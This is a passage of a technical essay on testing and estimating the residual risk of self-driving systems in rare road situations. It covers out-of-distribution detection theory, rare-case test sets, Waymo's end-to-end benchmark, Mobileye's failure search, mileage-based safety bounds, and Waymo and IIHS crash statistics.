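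Information about the test can also leak into the detector. Some methods train on example anomalies, which may resemble the benchmark's anomalies more closely than those on real roads do. The CLIP-based method got its best result on Lost & Found with additional prompts for out-of-distribution objects, so someone apparently had to describe the unexpected objects in words. A vision-language model may also have trained on pictures of the same kinds of object, in which case the benchmark tests recognition more than novelty detection.

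For the same reason, a developer cannot calculate the residual risk by multiplying the hazard rate by a 5% miss rate. This assumes that the detector is as good on unknown hazards as on the benchmark, and that it works equally well on inputs the main network gets wrong. But the detector and the main network often share internal features, so they may fail together.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, which asked whether an algorithm that trains only on familiar inputs can learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. Detection is "learnable" if, given enough data, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the best available detector, whatever familiar and unfamiliar inputs the setting allows. One theorem shows that in a setting where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable only if the available detectors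 include every possible way of labelling the inputs except calling everything unfamiliar.

Two domains can have the same familiar inputs but different unfamiliar ones. Their training data are then the same, so the algorithm cannot tell which domain it is in, and a limited family of detectors may not contain one that works for both. Guaranteeing that it does would require detectors that can represent every possible labelling of camera images, which no real network can do. The problem is worse when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. A hand-held sign whose holder is partly hidden may look exactly like a fixed one, and no threshold can separate two identical images.

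Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and observe that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They argue that earlier work was too strict in requiring one amount of data to be enough in every case. If the amount may depend on the case, several of the negative results become positive, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. This is more useful for designing a detector than for making a safety argument, because a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs look like may not be able to tell how much data their case requires.

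## Test sets built from rare cases

Even if no detector reliably flags unfamiliar inputs, a developer can collect rare cases and test the network on them. An ordinary test set is little help, because rare cases appear in it about as seldom as they do on the road. Suppose that 50 frames in a test set of 100,000 show a wheelchair user, and the network fails on 25 of them. These failures lower its overall accuracy by only 0.025 percentage points. A slight improvement on parked cars would more than offset that, so the overall score would rise even though the network fails on half the frames that show a wheelchair user.

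### What a small slice can show

The usual remedy is to score the 50 frames separately, as a slice of the test data. The failure rate on this slice is 50%, and if the frames are independent, the true rate is probably between 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but even its low end would be a serious problem.

It takes far more data to show that nothing is wrong. The calculation is the same as for a run of encounters without a new situation type. The highest failure rate f that is still reasonably compatible with n perfect results is the one at which (1 − f)^n equals 5%:

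| Independent examples, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A network that passes all 50 wheelchair frames could therefore miss about one wheelchair user in 17. As with counts of situation types, related frames make the evidence look stronger than it is. If all 50 frames show the same person crossing the road, the developer has only one independent example, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 95%.

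Abrecht and colleagues warn of a second problem with related frames. Near-identical images from one sequence can end up in both the training and test data, which makes the test unreliable. Cityscapes avoids this because each city appears in only one part of the dataset.

Testing many slices also produces false discoveries. Suppose a network fails on 2% of inputs of every kind, and a developer checks 200 slices of 50 examples each. Three or four slices will probably show a failure rate of 8% or more by chance. The developer should collect fresh examples of those types before concluding that the network fails on them more often.

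### Weighting by danger and by frequency

Slices don't solve the problem that some failures matter more than others. If a detector misses 10 pedestrians out of 1,000, its miss rate is 1% whether they were standing 100 metres away or directly in front of the vehicle. A safety-weighted score gives each example a weight w, which might depend on distance or on whether the person is about to cross:

weighted failure rate = (sum of w over the failures) / (sum of w over all examples).

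Abrecht and colleagues describe a related approach by Lyssenko and colleagues, who built a test set of relevant encounters with pedestrians and measured whether detections flickered from one frame to the next. Abrecht and colleagues would also measure a network's response time, because a late prediction can be as bad as a false one.

A test set for rare cases does not have to contain them in the proportions found on the road. If the aim is to find out how well a network detects wheelchair users, 3,000 examples are better than 50, however rare wheelchair users are. But the average over such a set says nothing about risk until the developer restores the road frequencies. For each situation type s, the developer needs the exposure p_s, the failure rate f_s and the average harm per failure c_s, and then adds up the products:

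risk = Σ p_s · f_s · c_s.

The figures below are invented, and the test set contains equal numbers of all three types.

| Situation type | Encounters per million miles | Failure rate in the test | Failures per million miles | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag blowing across the road | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Wheelchair user crossing at night | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 |
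| Motorcyclist lying in the road | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |

The average failure rate on this test set is about 19%, but the network would fail in only about 1% of such encounters on the road. Its failure rate is highest for the motorcyclist, and the plastic bag causes the most failures, but failures involving the wheelchair user account for nearly 90% of the expected harm.

Exposure is usually the least certain number in this calculation. A fleet that has met one fallen motorcyclist in 10 million miles would estimate the rate at 0.1 per million miles, but with only one encounter, the true rate could plausibly be 40 times lower or five times higher. Testing the network on thousands of pictures of fallen motorcyclists makes the estimated failure rate more precise but does not improve the estimate of exposure.

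### What counts as rare

*CODA* (2022), an early benchmark, tests whether detectors can find unusual objects. It consists of 1,500 selected scenes from real roads, with an average of four "corner cases" in each, such as a dog crossing a street, and covers more than 30 categories of object. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets achieved a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Recall is the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, here averaged over several standards for how closely its boxes must fit. A detector designed to find objects of unknown classes also failed to identify the new ones reliably. These results are mainly of historical interest, since more recent methods do much better on the road-anomaly benchmarks described earlier.

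Work on long-tailed 3D detection, where the network places a 3D box around each object, usually defines a class as rare if the dataset contains few labelled examples of it. Pushchairs can therefore be a rare class even though they are common on pavements. This definition is easy to apply and useful for comparing training methods, but it leaves out unlabelled classes. It also misses rare behaviour, because a pedestrian doing something very strange still counts as an ordinary pedestrian.

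Waymo, which operates robotaxis, released a benchmark based on whole situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with images from eight cameras. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, although that many segments would last about 22 hours. The set has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. A system receives the images up to a critical moment and must plan the vehicle's path for the next five seconds.

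To find the segments, Xu and colleagues wrote rules for ten categories, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles that cut in, and debris. An eleventh category holds segments that fit none of these. One rule covers people in uniform directing traffic, which would include the construction worker with a stop sign. In one collection of 6,391,012 miles, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of these, or roughly 0.03% of the driving.

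That figure is the share of miles for all the categories combined. In 10,000 miles of driving, which many people cover in a year, 0.03% is 3 miles, or about 18 segments at 30 miles per hour. These situations are therefore unusual but not extremely rare. In domains A and B, by comparison, a vehicle met one hazard per 100,000 miles. Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives a frequency of less than 0.003%, ten times lower than the paper's figure, and doesn't explain the difference.

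Xu and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the rarity of scenes in several datasets from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of the Waymo scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset scored higher than the others throughout. But the prompt defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so the rating combines how unusual a scene is with how difficult it looks. It also doesn't measure how often a scene occurs, as a count would.

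### How Waymo scores a plan

There is often more than one good way to drive through an odd situation, so comparing a plan with what the recorded vehicle did can unfairly penalize a good plan. Waymo instead uses a rater feedback score. For each critical moment, trained raters choose three possible paths and score them out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable.

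The benchmark then compares the system's plan with the three paths at 3 and 5 seconds. A plan that stays close enough to a path receives that path's mark. At higher speeds, "close enough" after 5 seconds means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise, and at very low speeds it means half of that. Outside this region, the score falls according to

mark × 0.1^(d − 1),

where d is the distance from the path divided by the permitted distance, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. A plan twice as far away as permitted therefore keeps only a tenth of the mark. No plan scores below 4, however, and the final result is an average over the categories.

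This method can reward sensible manoeuvres that a fixed rule would punish, such as driving partly off the road to avoid a crash. It also works when the obstacle is a flock of birds, for which a collision rate is hard to calculate. A supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), compares the method with a simulation in which other road users react to the vehicle. The raters' marks agreed with the simulation on the best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance from the recorded path. The vehicle in this experiment followed the rated paths, so the result supports the raters' judgement more than the method's treatment of plans that fall between those paths.

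The score has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. Under the written rules, a path with one near miss and no other fault would get 8 out of 10, although raters can deduct more if several faults coincide. Also, because no scene can score below 4, a high average can still hide very poor results on some scenes. A system that scores 9 on 82% of the scenes and 4 on the other 18% averages 8.1, which is about the current record.

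### Current results

Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Poutine* the vision-language model that led Waymo's 2025 challenge. They trained it on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours from the Waymo set, then tuned it with the raters' scores. *DriveMA* (2026) also uses a language model and trains it so that the manoeuvre it describes matches the path it plans.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, use a network without language. It proposes 64 paths and processes the full-resolution image again along each one before choosing, because a pedestrian 40 metres ahead may occupy only a tiny part of the image. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, add a controller to an existing model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. That reasoning is often wrong, so the controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning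 influences the path.

| System | Score on the hidden test set (4 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Rowe and colleagues | 7.99 |
| *DriveMA*, larger version | 8.079 |
| Sun and colleagues | 8.110 |
| Seo and Joa | 8.135 |

The last figure seems to be the highest published so far. Sun and colleagues claim the best score only among the methods they compare, which don't include Seo and Joa's. The two scores differ by 0.025, which may not mean much. If scores on individual scenes typically differ from the average by about 2 points, the average over 1,505 scenes has a standard error of about 0.05. Testing both systems on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise, but probably not enough to show which system is better.

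A score of 8.135 on the hidden test set doesn't show that a system has matched the recorded driving. Rowe and colleagues report that the paths the recorded vehicles took score only 8.13, but that figure is for the validation set. An earlier version of their own system scored 8.12 on that set and 7.91 on the test set. Some of the recorded driving was also automated, so it isn't a purely human baseline.

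Scores also vary by category, which an average does not show. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scores 8.060 overall but 7.251 on "Spotlight", a group of difficult scenes that Xu and colleagues selected by hand after a search for unusual objects. Sun and colleagues' model scores 8.768 in construction zones and 7.854 in scenes with cyclists.

It is less clear how much a system gains from training on rare cases. A version that Rowe and colleagues trained only on the Japanese recordings scored 7.74 on Waymo's validation set, and adding the Waymo training data raised this to 8.12. For a simpler system, Xu and colleagues found that training on the rare segments raised the score from 7.14 to 7.22, while extra cameras and choosing among several sampled plans together added twice as much. Knowledge of ordinary driving is evidently enough to score fairly well on this benchmark. That could mean networks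 generalise well to rare situations, or that many of the selected situations don't require unusual behaviour.

Researchers have also begun to train directly for the score. Rowe and colleagues used it as the reward in the last stage of training, and Sun and colleagues train their network to predict it. Such training may well improve driving, but it also teaches a system what these raters like in these categories. Waymo limits each participant to six test submissions every 30 days, which slows but does not stop the leak of information from the hidden set. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open.

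### Searching recordings for rare cases

Companies with large fleets have far more video than people can watch, so they need software to find clips that may be worth keeping. The software can score each scene for rarity by counting how often its elements occur or by querying a vision-language model. It can also use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network calculates from clips so that similar clips get similar numbers. A developer can then search for the clips most similar to one of a wheelchair user at night, or for clips that have no close match.

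Searching by embedding finds clips that the network represents similarly, but they may not be similar in the ways that matter for driving. A worker holding a stop sign and a pedestrian leaning on one could have similar embeddings, although they require different responses.

Waymo's search left people only 0.1% of the miles to check, and about 30% of those were worth keeping. These figures don't measure how many good examples the rules missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the other 99.9%. The rules rely on automatically generated labels, so an object that the labeling software missed could not trigger a rule about objects. Searching with Gemini, as was done for the "Spotlight" scenes, may recover some of these objects, but only if someone thinks to search for them.

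Many developers search for a network's mistakes. This is an efficient way to choose training data but a misleading way to compare networks. If two networks each fail independently on 1% of rare cases, then on a test set made up of the first network's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 99%. On the second network's failures, the scores are reversed. For the same reason, a newly trained network can look much better than its predecessor when it is tested on the predecessor's failures.

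### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye's Meteor, introduced earlier in the dispute over whether anyone can enumerate the tail, automates the search for mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe its aim as a game between two players:

min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s).

The network f_θ has adjustable parameters θ, and ℓ is its error on an input x with the correct answer y. G(s) supplies variations of scenario s. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average error, and training then adjusts θ to reduce that error. A very rare scenario hardly affects the average error in ordinary training, but here it could be the only scenario that determines how θ is adjusted.

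One round works as follows:

1. Meteor takes a failure of the current network and suggests a cause in words. In one example, the network seems to need a clearly visible head, torso and legs, and so overlooks people who are partly hidden or wearing bulky clothes.
2. It writes several search queries based on this idea, such as "Torso visible, no legs".
3. It retrieves matching clips from an index of millions of hours of driving. The index holds embeddings of each clip, a description of about 120 words, and scores for properties such as visibility and rarity.
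4. It tests the network on the most informative clips. If the error is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the idea and treats the failure as reproducible.
5. It passes the examples on for training, together with generated ones if there are too few real clips.

The fourth step helps guard against plausible but wrong explanations of one mistake, though how well it works depends on how Meteor chooses the clips. If "most informative" means the clips on which the network does worst, almost any idea would pass. A program that tests thousands of ideas will also confirm some by chance, as in the example of the 200 slices, unless it corrects for the number of tests.

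The objective leaves out exposure, and it includes severity only if the error measure does. If the network fails on 60% of carnival floats and 40% of fallen motorcyclists, the maximum is the error on the floats. A developer concerned with risk would multiply each scenario's error by its exposure and harm before choosing the largest. Estimates of how often each scenario occurs are hard to get, so the plain maximum may be a reasonable choice for training, although it doesn't measure residual risk.

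Fixing one scenario can also make others worse. Abrecht and colleagues note that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on the rest, so a developer needs to test old and new scenarios after each round of training, using clips the network was not trained on.

Neither the essay nor a companion article, Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), reports measured results, such as error rates before and after retraining or the number of failure types Meteor has found. The most useful experiment would train one network on Meteor's examples, one on the same number of randomly chosen examples, and one on examples from a simple rarity search, then test all three on new recordings. Earlier evidence that rare scenarios help more than random ones makes some benefit likely, but it doesn't show that naming the failures adds anything.

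### Generated scenes

Some situations are too rare for any search to find enough examples, and others are too dangerous to stage. For these, Mobileye uses a simulator called Genario, which recreates a failure as a photorealistic scene and then changes the weather, the light, the road layout or the shape and position of an obstacle. Other developers can use world models, networks that learn how scenes develop over time and can generate video of what might happen next.

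Generated scenes are particularly useful for finding out what causes a failure. A developer can change only the fog and see when the network stops detecting a fallen motorcyclist. Real recordings rarely allow this because the fog, the road and the motorcyclist all differ from one recording to the next.

The reliability of the results depends on how well the generated scenes represent real ones. A network might miss a generated motorcyclist because of an odd texture that no camera would record, or detect one easily because the generator always draws people in typical poses.

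Current generators make mistakes with unusual events. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) tests image and video models on rare physical interactions and analyses how they fail. Automatic scores and human judges ranked the models similarly, with Sora-2 as the best video model. This suggests that developers can use automatic scores to choose between generators, but it doesn't show that the best generator is accurate enough to test a vehicle.

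A developer can't check a generated event against a recording that doesn't exist, but can test the generator on rare events that were filmed and kept out of its training data. Suppose the developer generates a copy of each of 200 filmed events, and the network fails on 20 of the originals and 20 of the copies. The failure rates match, but if the network fails on both the original and the copy for only two events, that is the overlap expected by chance, and the copies don't show which originals the network fails on. The developer therefore has to compare the results event by event.

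When nobody has filmed an event, the developer can still check parts of the generated scene. An aeroplane should have the right size and cast its shadow in the right direction, and a falling motorcycle should slide a plausible distance. The developer can gather some of the evidence on a test track, for instance with a dummy lying in the road. Such checks can expose bad scenes, but a scene that passes them all may still lack a feature of the real event that nobody thought to check. *Diagnosing the long tail* calls Genario's scenes realistic but does not explain how Mobileye tests this.

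A developer could simulate a million perfectly realistic scenes of aeroplanes on roads and still not know how often a vehicle will meet one. Simulation can support probability estimates only if the developer also knows how likely the simulated conditions are.

### Cases outside the set

A test set of rare cases contains what somebody managed to find or imagine. Reweighting can correct the proportions of the types in it, but no weight can bring in a type with no examples. If M is the missing mass, here the combined probability of all the types absent from the test set, the most that a developer can say is

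failure rate on the road ≤ Σ p_s · f_s + M,

where the sum covers only the types in the set. M stays in full because the network might fail on every absent type. A developer who has limited M to 1% of encounters and then gets a perfect score on everything in the set has shown only that the network fails in at most 1% of encounters.

The network will probably do well on some types that the set lacks, but its score is weak evidence of this, because the included types differ systematically from the missing ones. People could describe the included types with a rule, retrieve them with a search or think of them, and developers have often trained on similar examples. Mobileye's search also leaves out unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions, which the company calls "black swans".

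In *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) similarly object that methods that learn from collected failures may not help with a case the vehicle meets for the first time. They propose a planner that becomes more cautious when it has little relevant data. It uses an ensemble of models to predict how other road users will move, and judges each possible action by the worst outcome that any of them predicts. In simulation, the vehicle avoided potential collisions in rare cases without losing average speed in typical ones. The method assumes that a sufficiently cautious action would prevent the accident and, as is usual with ensembles, the models can all make the same mistake.

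A more cautious planner may reduce the risk from absent types, but the developer still has to measure that risk. This requires encounters that nobody selected, so the developer has to record ordinary driving and count the failures.

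## Estimating residual risk from miles driven

Ordinary driving contains rare situations in their true proportions, including types that nobody has named. A developer can therefore estimate residual risk by counting the harm done over enough miles, without listing the situations that cause it. The drawback is that rarer harm takes more miles to measure.

The sum that weighted a rare-case test set by exposure p_s, failure rate f_s and harm per failure c_s also gives the residual risk, provided that it covers every situation type in the operational design domain. With exposure measured in encounters per mile, it has two parts:

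residual risk = Σ p_s · f_s · c_s (types seen) + Σ p_s · f_s · c_s (types not yet seen).

Developers can estimate the risk from each previously seen type of hazard separately. For unseen types, they can only multiply three overall figures: how often the vehicle meets such a hazard, how often it mishandles one, and how much harm follows.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a vehicle meets an unseen type of hazard once per 100,000 miles, mishandles 10% of them, and causes a fatal crash in 1% of those cases. Then

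1/100,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1/100,000,000,

or one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

Human drivers in the United States do slightly worse. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, quotes a surgeon's figure of more than 39,000 road deaths in 2024, and Waymo puts the country's mileage at 3.2 trillion for 2022. Dividing deaths by miles gives about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 82 million. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses slightly older figures of one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for the United Kingdom.

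If each fatal crash kills one person, unseen hazards alone would make the imaginary vehicle cause about four-fifths as many deaths as human drivers do. A developer who wanted to match human drivers could allow few deaths from mistakes in familiar situations.

This result depends heavily on the three inputs. If each were three times higher, the vehicle would have a fatal crash every 3.7 million miles, and if each were three times lower, every 2.7 billion. A Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass helps estimate the first input, but nobody can measure how a vehicle handles hazards that have not appeared. An alternative is to count deaths directly instead of estimating the three inputs.

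### A record without deaths

Suppose that fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). As with a test slice that shows no failures, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

If a fleet has driven 30 million miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is at most one per 10 million miles.

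Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning in a 2016 study for RAND, an American research institute. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, for which the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. In the abstract, reprinted on Schneier on Security, they conclude that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions, and sometimes hundreds of billions, of miles. The fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far.

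The 275-million-mile test is also hard to pass. A vehicle as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death, and a vehicle ten times safer would have a 74% chance. One death during the test would raise the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, though it would not prove that the vehicle is dangerous. The developer would then need 435 million miles with only that one death to reach the same conclusion.

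Showing a small improvement in safety takes many more miles than showing a large one. In 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths at Kalra and Paddock's rate, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 96. Chance often moves counts of this size by 10 or more, so even 11 billion miles would only just be enough to tell the two apart. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 600 million miles would give a good chance of showing that it was safer.

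### Using evidence from before the drive

The 3/n bound does not use anything the developer knew before the vehicle drove its first mile, such as the results of tests and design reviews. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the driving record. They usually require a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate, and the details of any particular prior would be difficult to justify.

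Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement about the prior, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it. In a simple version, the assessor states a probability θ that the vehicle's fatality rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The aim is to show that the rate is no higher than a less demanding target p.

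In the least favourable case, a vehicle that meets the goal has a rate of exactly ε, because a lower rate would make a clean record more likely. A vehicle that does not meet the goal has a rate just above p, so it misses the target but has the best possible chance of a clean record anyway. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the vehicle meets the target is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

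For example, let p be Kalra and Paddock's human rate, and let ε be a tenth of it.

| Prior probability that the vehicle is at least ten times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts 90% sure that the vehicle meets the target needs far fewer than 275 million miles. One who starts at 50% needs slightly more than 275 million, because the Bayesian method and the 3/n rule define confidence differently. Under the 3/n rule, a vehicle exactly at the human fatality rate would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a fatality. The Bayesian figure is the probability that this vehicle meets the target, given its record and the assessor's prior.

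In this simple version, a single death reduces confidence in the target to zero under the least favourable prior. The assessor has said only that the rate might be at or below ε, which includes zero, and a vehicle with a rate of zero could not have caused a death. To keep confidence above zero, the assessor must also state a lower limit for the rate, such as one death per 100 billion miles.

The result also depends on where θ comes from. An assessor who is 90% sure because the vehicle passed every known test is already assuming that the vehicle copes well with untested situations. In domain B, where nearly all the hazards belong to unseen types, that means assuming most of what the driving was supposed to show. The method makes this assumption explicit, so others can challenge it, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

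### Rare events that do great harm

The 3/n bound applies to the total rate of fatal crashes, whether ten types of situation cause them or 100,000, as long as future driving resembles past driving. A long tail of situation types therefore does not by itself weaken the bound. But the bound limits only the frequency of these crashes, which can be a poor guide to how much harm they do when harm is heavy-tailed.

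Suppose a fleet has a minor crash every 100,000 miles, which does 1 unit of harm, and a catastrophe every billion miles, which does 10,000 units. Each adds 0.00001 units per mile, so the true average is 0.00002. After 100 million miles, the fleet has had about 1,000 minor crashes, and there is a 90% chance that it has not yet had a catastrophe. If it has not, the measured average is close to 0.00001, half the true value, and has been steady for a long time. If a catastrophe then happens, the measured average jumps elevenfold, to more than five times the true value.

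Power-law tails produce a less extreme version of this. If the probability that a crash does more than x units of harm falls as x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the average harm is finite but its variance is infinite. The error of the measured average then typically shrinks as n^(−(1−1/α)), where n is the number of crashes. For α = 1.5, a tenfold improvement in accuracy takes about 1,000 times as many crashes, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite. The harm from a real crash has an upper limit, so the true variance is finite, but a fleet may drive for a very long time before that limit affects its estimates.

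Ordinary road crashes rarely kill more than a few people, so the greater concern is that one cause could affect many vehicles at once. Koopman and Widen describe a faulty software update that leads to a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it, and a power cut that disables traffic lights around hundreds of vehicles. Unlike human drivers, vehicles in a fleet can all start making the same mistake at once. A malfunction in Wuhan has already stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

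By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless vehicles had covered 271.3 million miles without an event that killed 100 people. The 3/n rule therefore limits the rate of such events to at most one per 90 million miles. At that rate, they would kill about 110 people per 100 million miles, roughly 90 times as many as human drivers do. Nobody thinks the true figure is close to that, but confidence that it is lower has to come from the design of the vehicles and the way the company releases software, because the mileage is too small to show it.

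Adding vehicles would not necessarily expose a fleet to more rare events. The number of city-wide events it encounters depends on how many cities it operates in and how long it operates there. If each city has a major power cut once in 20 years, a fleet in five cities will encounter one about every four years, whether it has 100 vehicles or 10,000.

### New software and new cities

The 3/n calculation treats all the miles as tests of the same vehicle in the same conditions, but developers keep changing the software and moving into new places. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that every change of equipment, software or operating area can make past data less useful for predicting future risk.

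Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.8 million a week. If the company released a major update every six weeks and counted only the miles driven since the last one, it would never have more than about 23 million miles of evidence. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be one per 7.7 million miles.

Restarting the mile count after each update is too pessimistic, since most updates leave most of the system's behaviour unchanged. But an update can improve average performance while introducing a serious fault in a rare situation, so counting every old mile in full is too optimistic. A developer needs separate evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, such as a comparison of the two on the same recordings. That evidence is weakest for rare situations missing from the recordings.

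### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes far more about its mileage and crashes than other robotaxi companies do. It compares the crashes in its driverless operations with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area until June 2026. Some of the counts are calculated from the published percentages and differences. The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own count.

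| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% (63–92%) |

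Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is marginal next to the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, which limits direct comparison. Waymo has a good answer, which is that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, so the size of the national total makes little difference. Waymo's 183 crashes are far fewer than the expected 1,024.

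The estimate of 1,024 is more open to question. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The company also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its own vehicles drive most.

The serious-injury figure is also uncertain. Waymo's edition for December 2025, which covered 170.7 million miles, also implies three crashes with a serious injury or death, so the total did not rise over the next 100 million miles. At the earlier rate, the chance of no such crash over that distance was about 17%, so this may just be luck. But Waymo counts a crash in this category only after it has obtained the police report, and marks other cases as unknown, so some recent crashes may still be missing.

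### An outside check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, took a different approach from Waymo's. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to tell the federal government about even trivial contacts, such as a parking-gate arm hitting the vehicle, which most drivers would not report to the police. The researchers read the description of each reported incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the vehicle.

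The analysis started with 977 separate incidents involving several companies between July 2021 and December 2024. It excluded 241, mostly because the incident was not really a crash, happened off public roads or occurred under manual control. It classed 159 of the remaining 736 as incidents that people would or might have reported. Waymo's vehicles were involved in 89 of these, 64 of them while driverless.

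| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hitting or being hit by a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Hitting or being hit by a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
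| Any non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The overall rate was therefore 68% lower than for human drivers. Engadget reported a reduction of roughly 65% for "last year", but the study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's rate 3% above the human one, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 4%. The difference comes from rounding, and Waymo had only two such crashes in Austin, too few for a reliable comparison.

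The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes fully explains the corresponding gap in Phoenix, but in San Francisco a factor of about 3.6 remains. Much of this is probably because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its vehicles work. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, but its claim of a 90% reduction in San Francisco depends on how well its model estimates the risk of individual streets. Waymo's latest injury rate would be about 47% below the lower benchmark.

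Empty vehicles also make injuries less likely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. If those crashes had hurt people as often as the crashes with someone on board, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 0.6 per million miles. The comparable human rate is 1.7, so empty vehicles explain only part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

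Another objection is that Waymo's vehicles are new and full of safety equipment, while many human drivers have old cars. Koopman and Widen call the possible result a "risk subsidy". Automatic emergency braking could reduce a vehicle's risk so much that it remains safer than the average car even when a mediocre computer driver adds risk. The 91% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead fits this explanation, since emergency braking is designed to prevent such crashes. The explanation is less convincing for the 61% reduction in side-on and angled crashes that Teoh and colleagues found. A comparison with people driving equally modern cars would help to separate the effect of the equipment from that of the computer driver.

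Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before its members price automated miles differently. David Harkey, head of the IIHS, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae. His researchers had to remove duplicate reports and read hundreds of descriptions by hand, and only Waymo published the mileage they needed to calculate crash rates.

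### What is known about deaths

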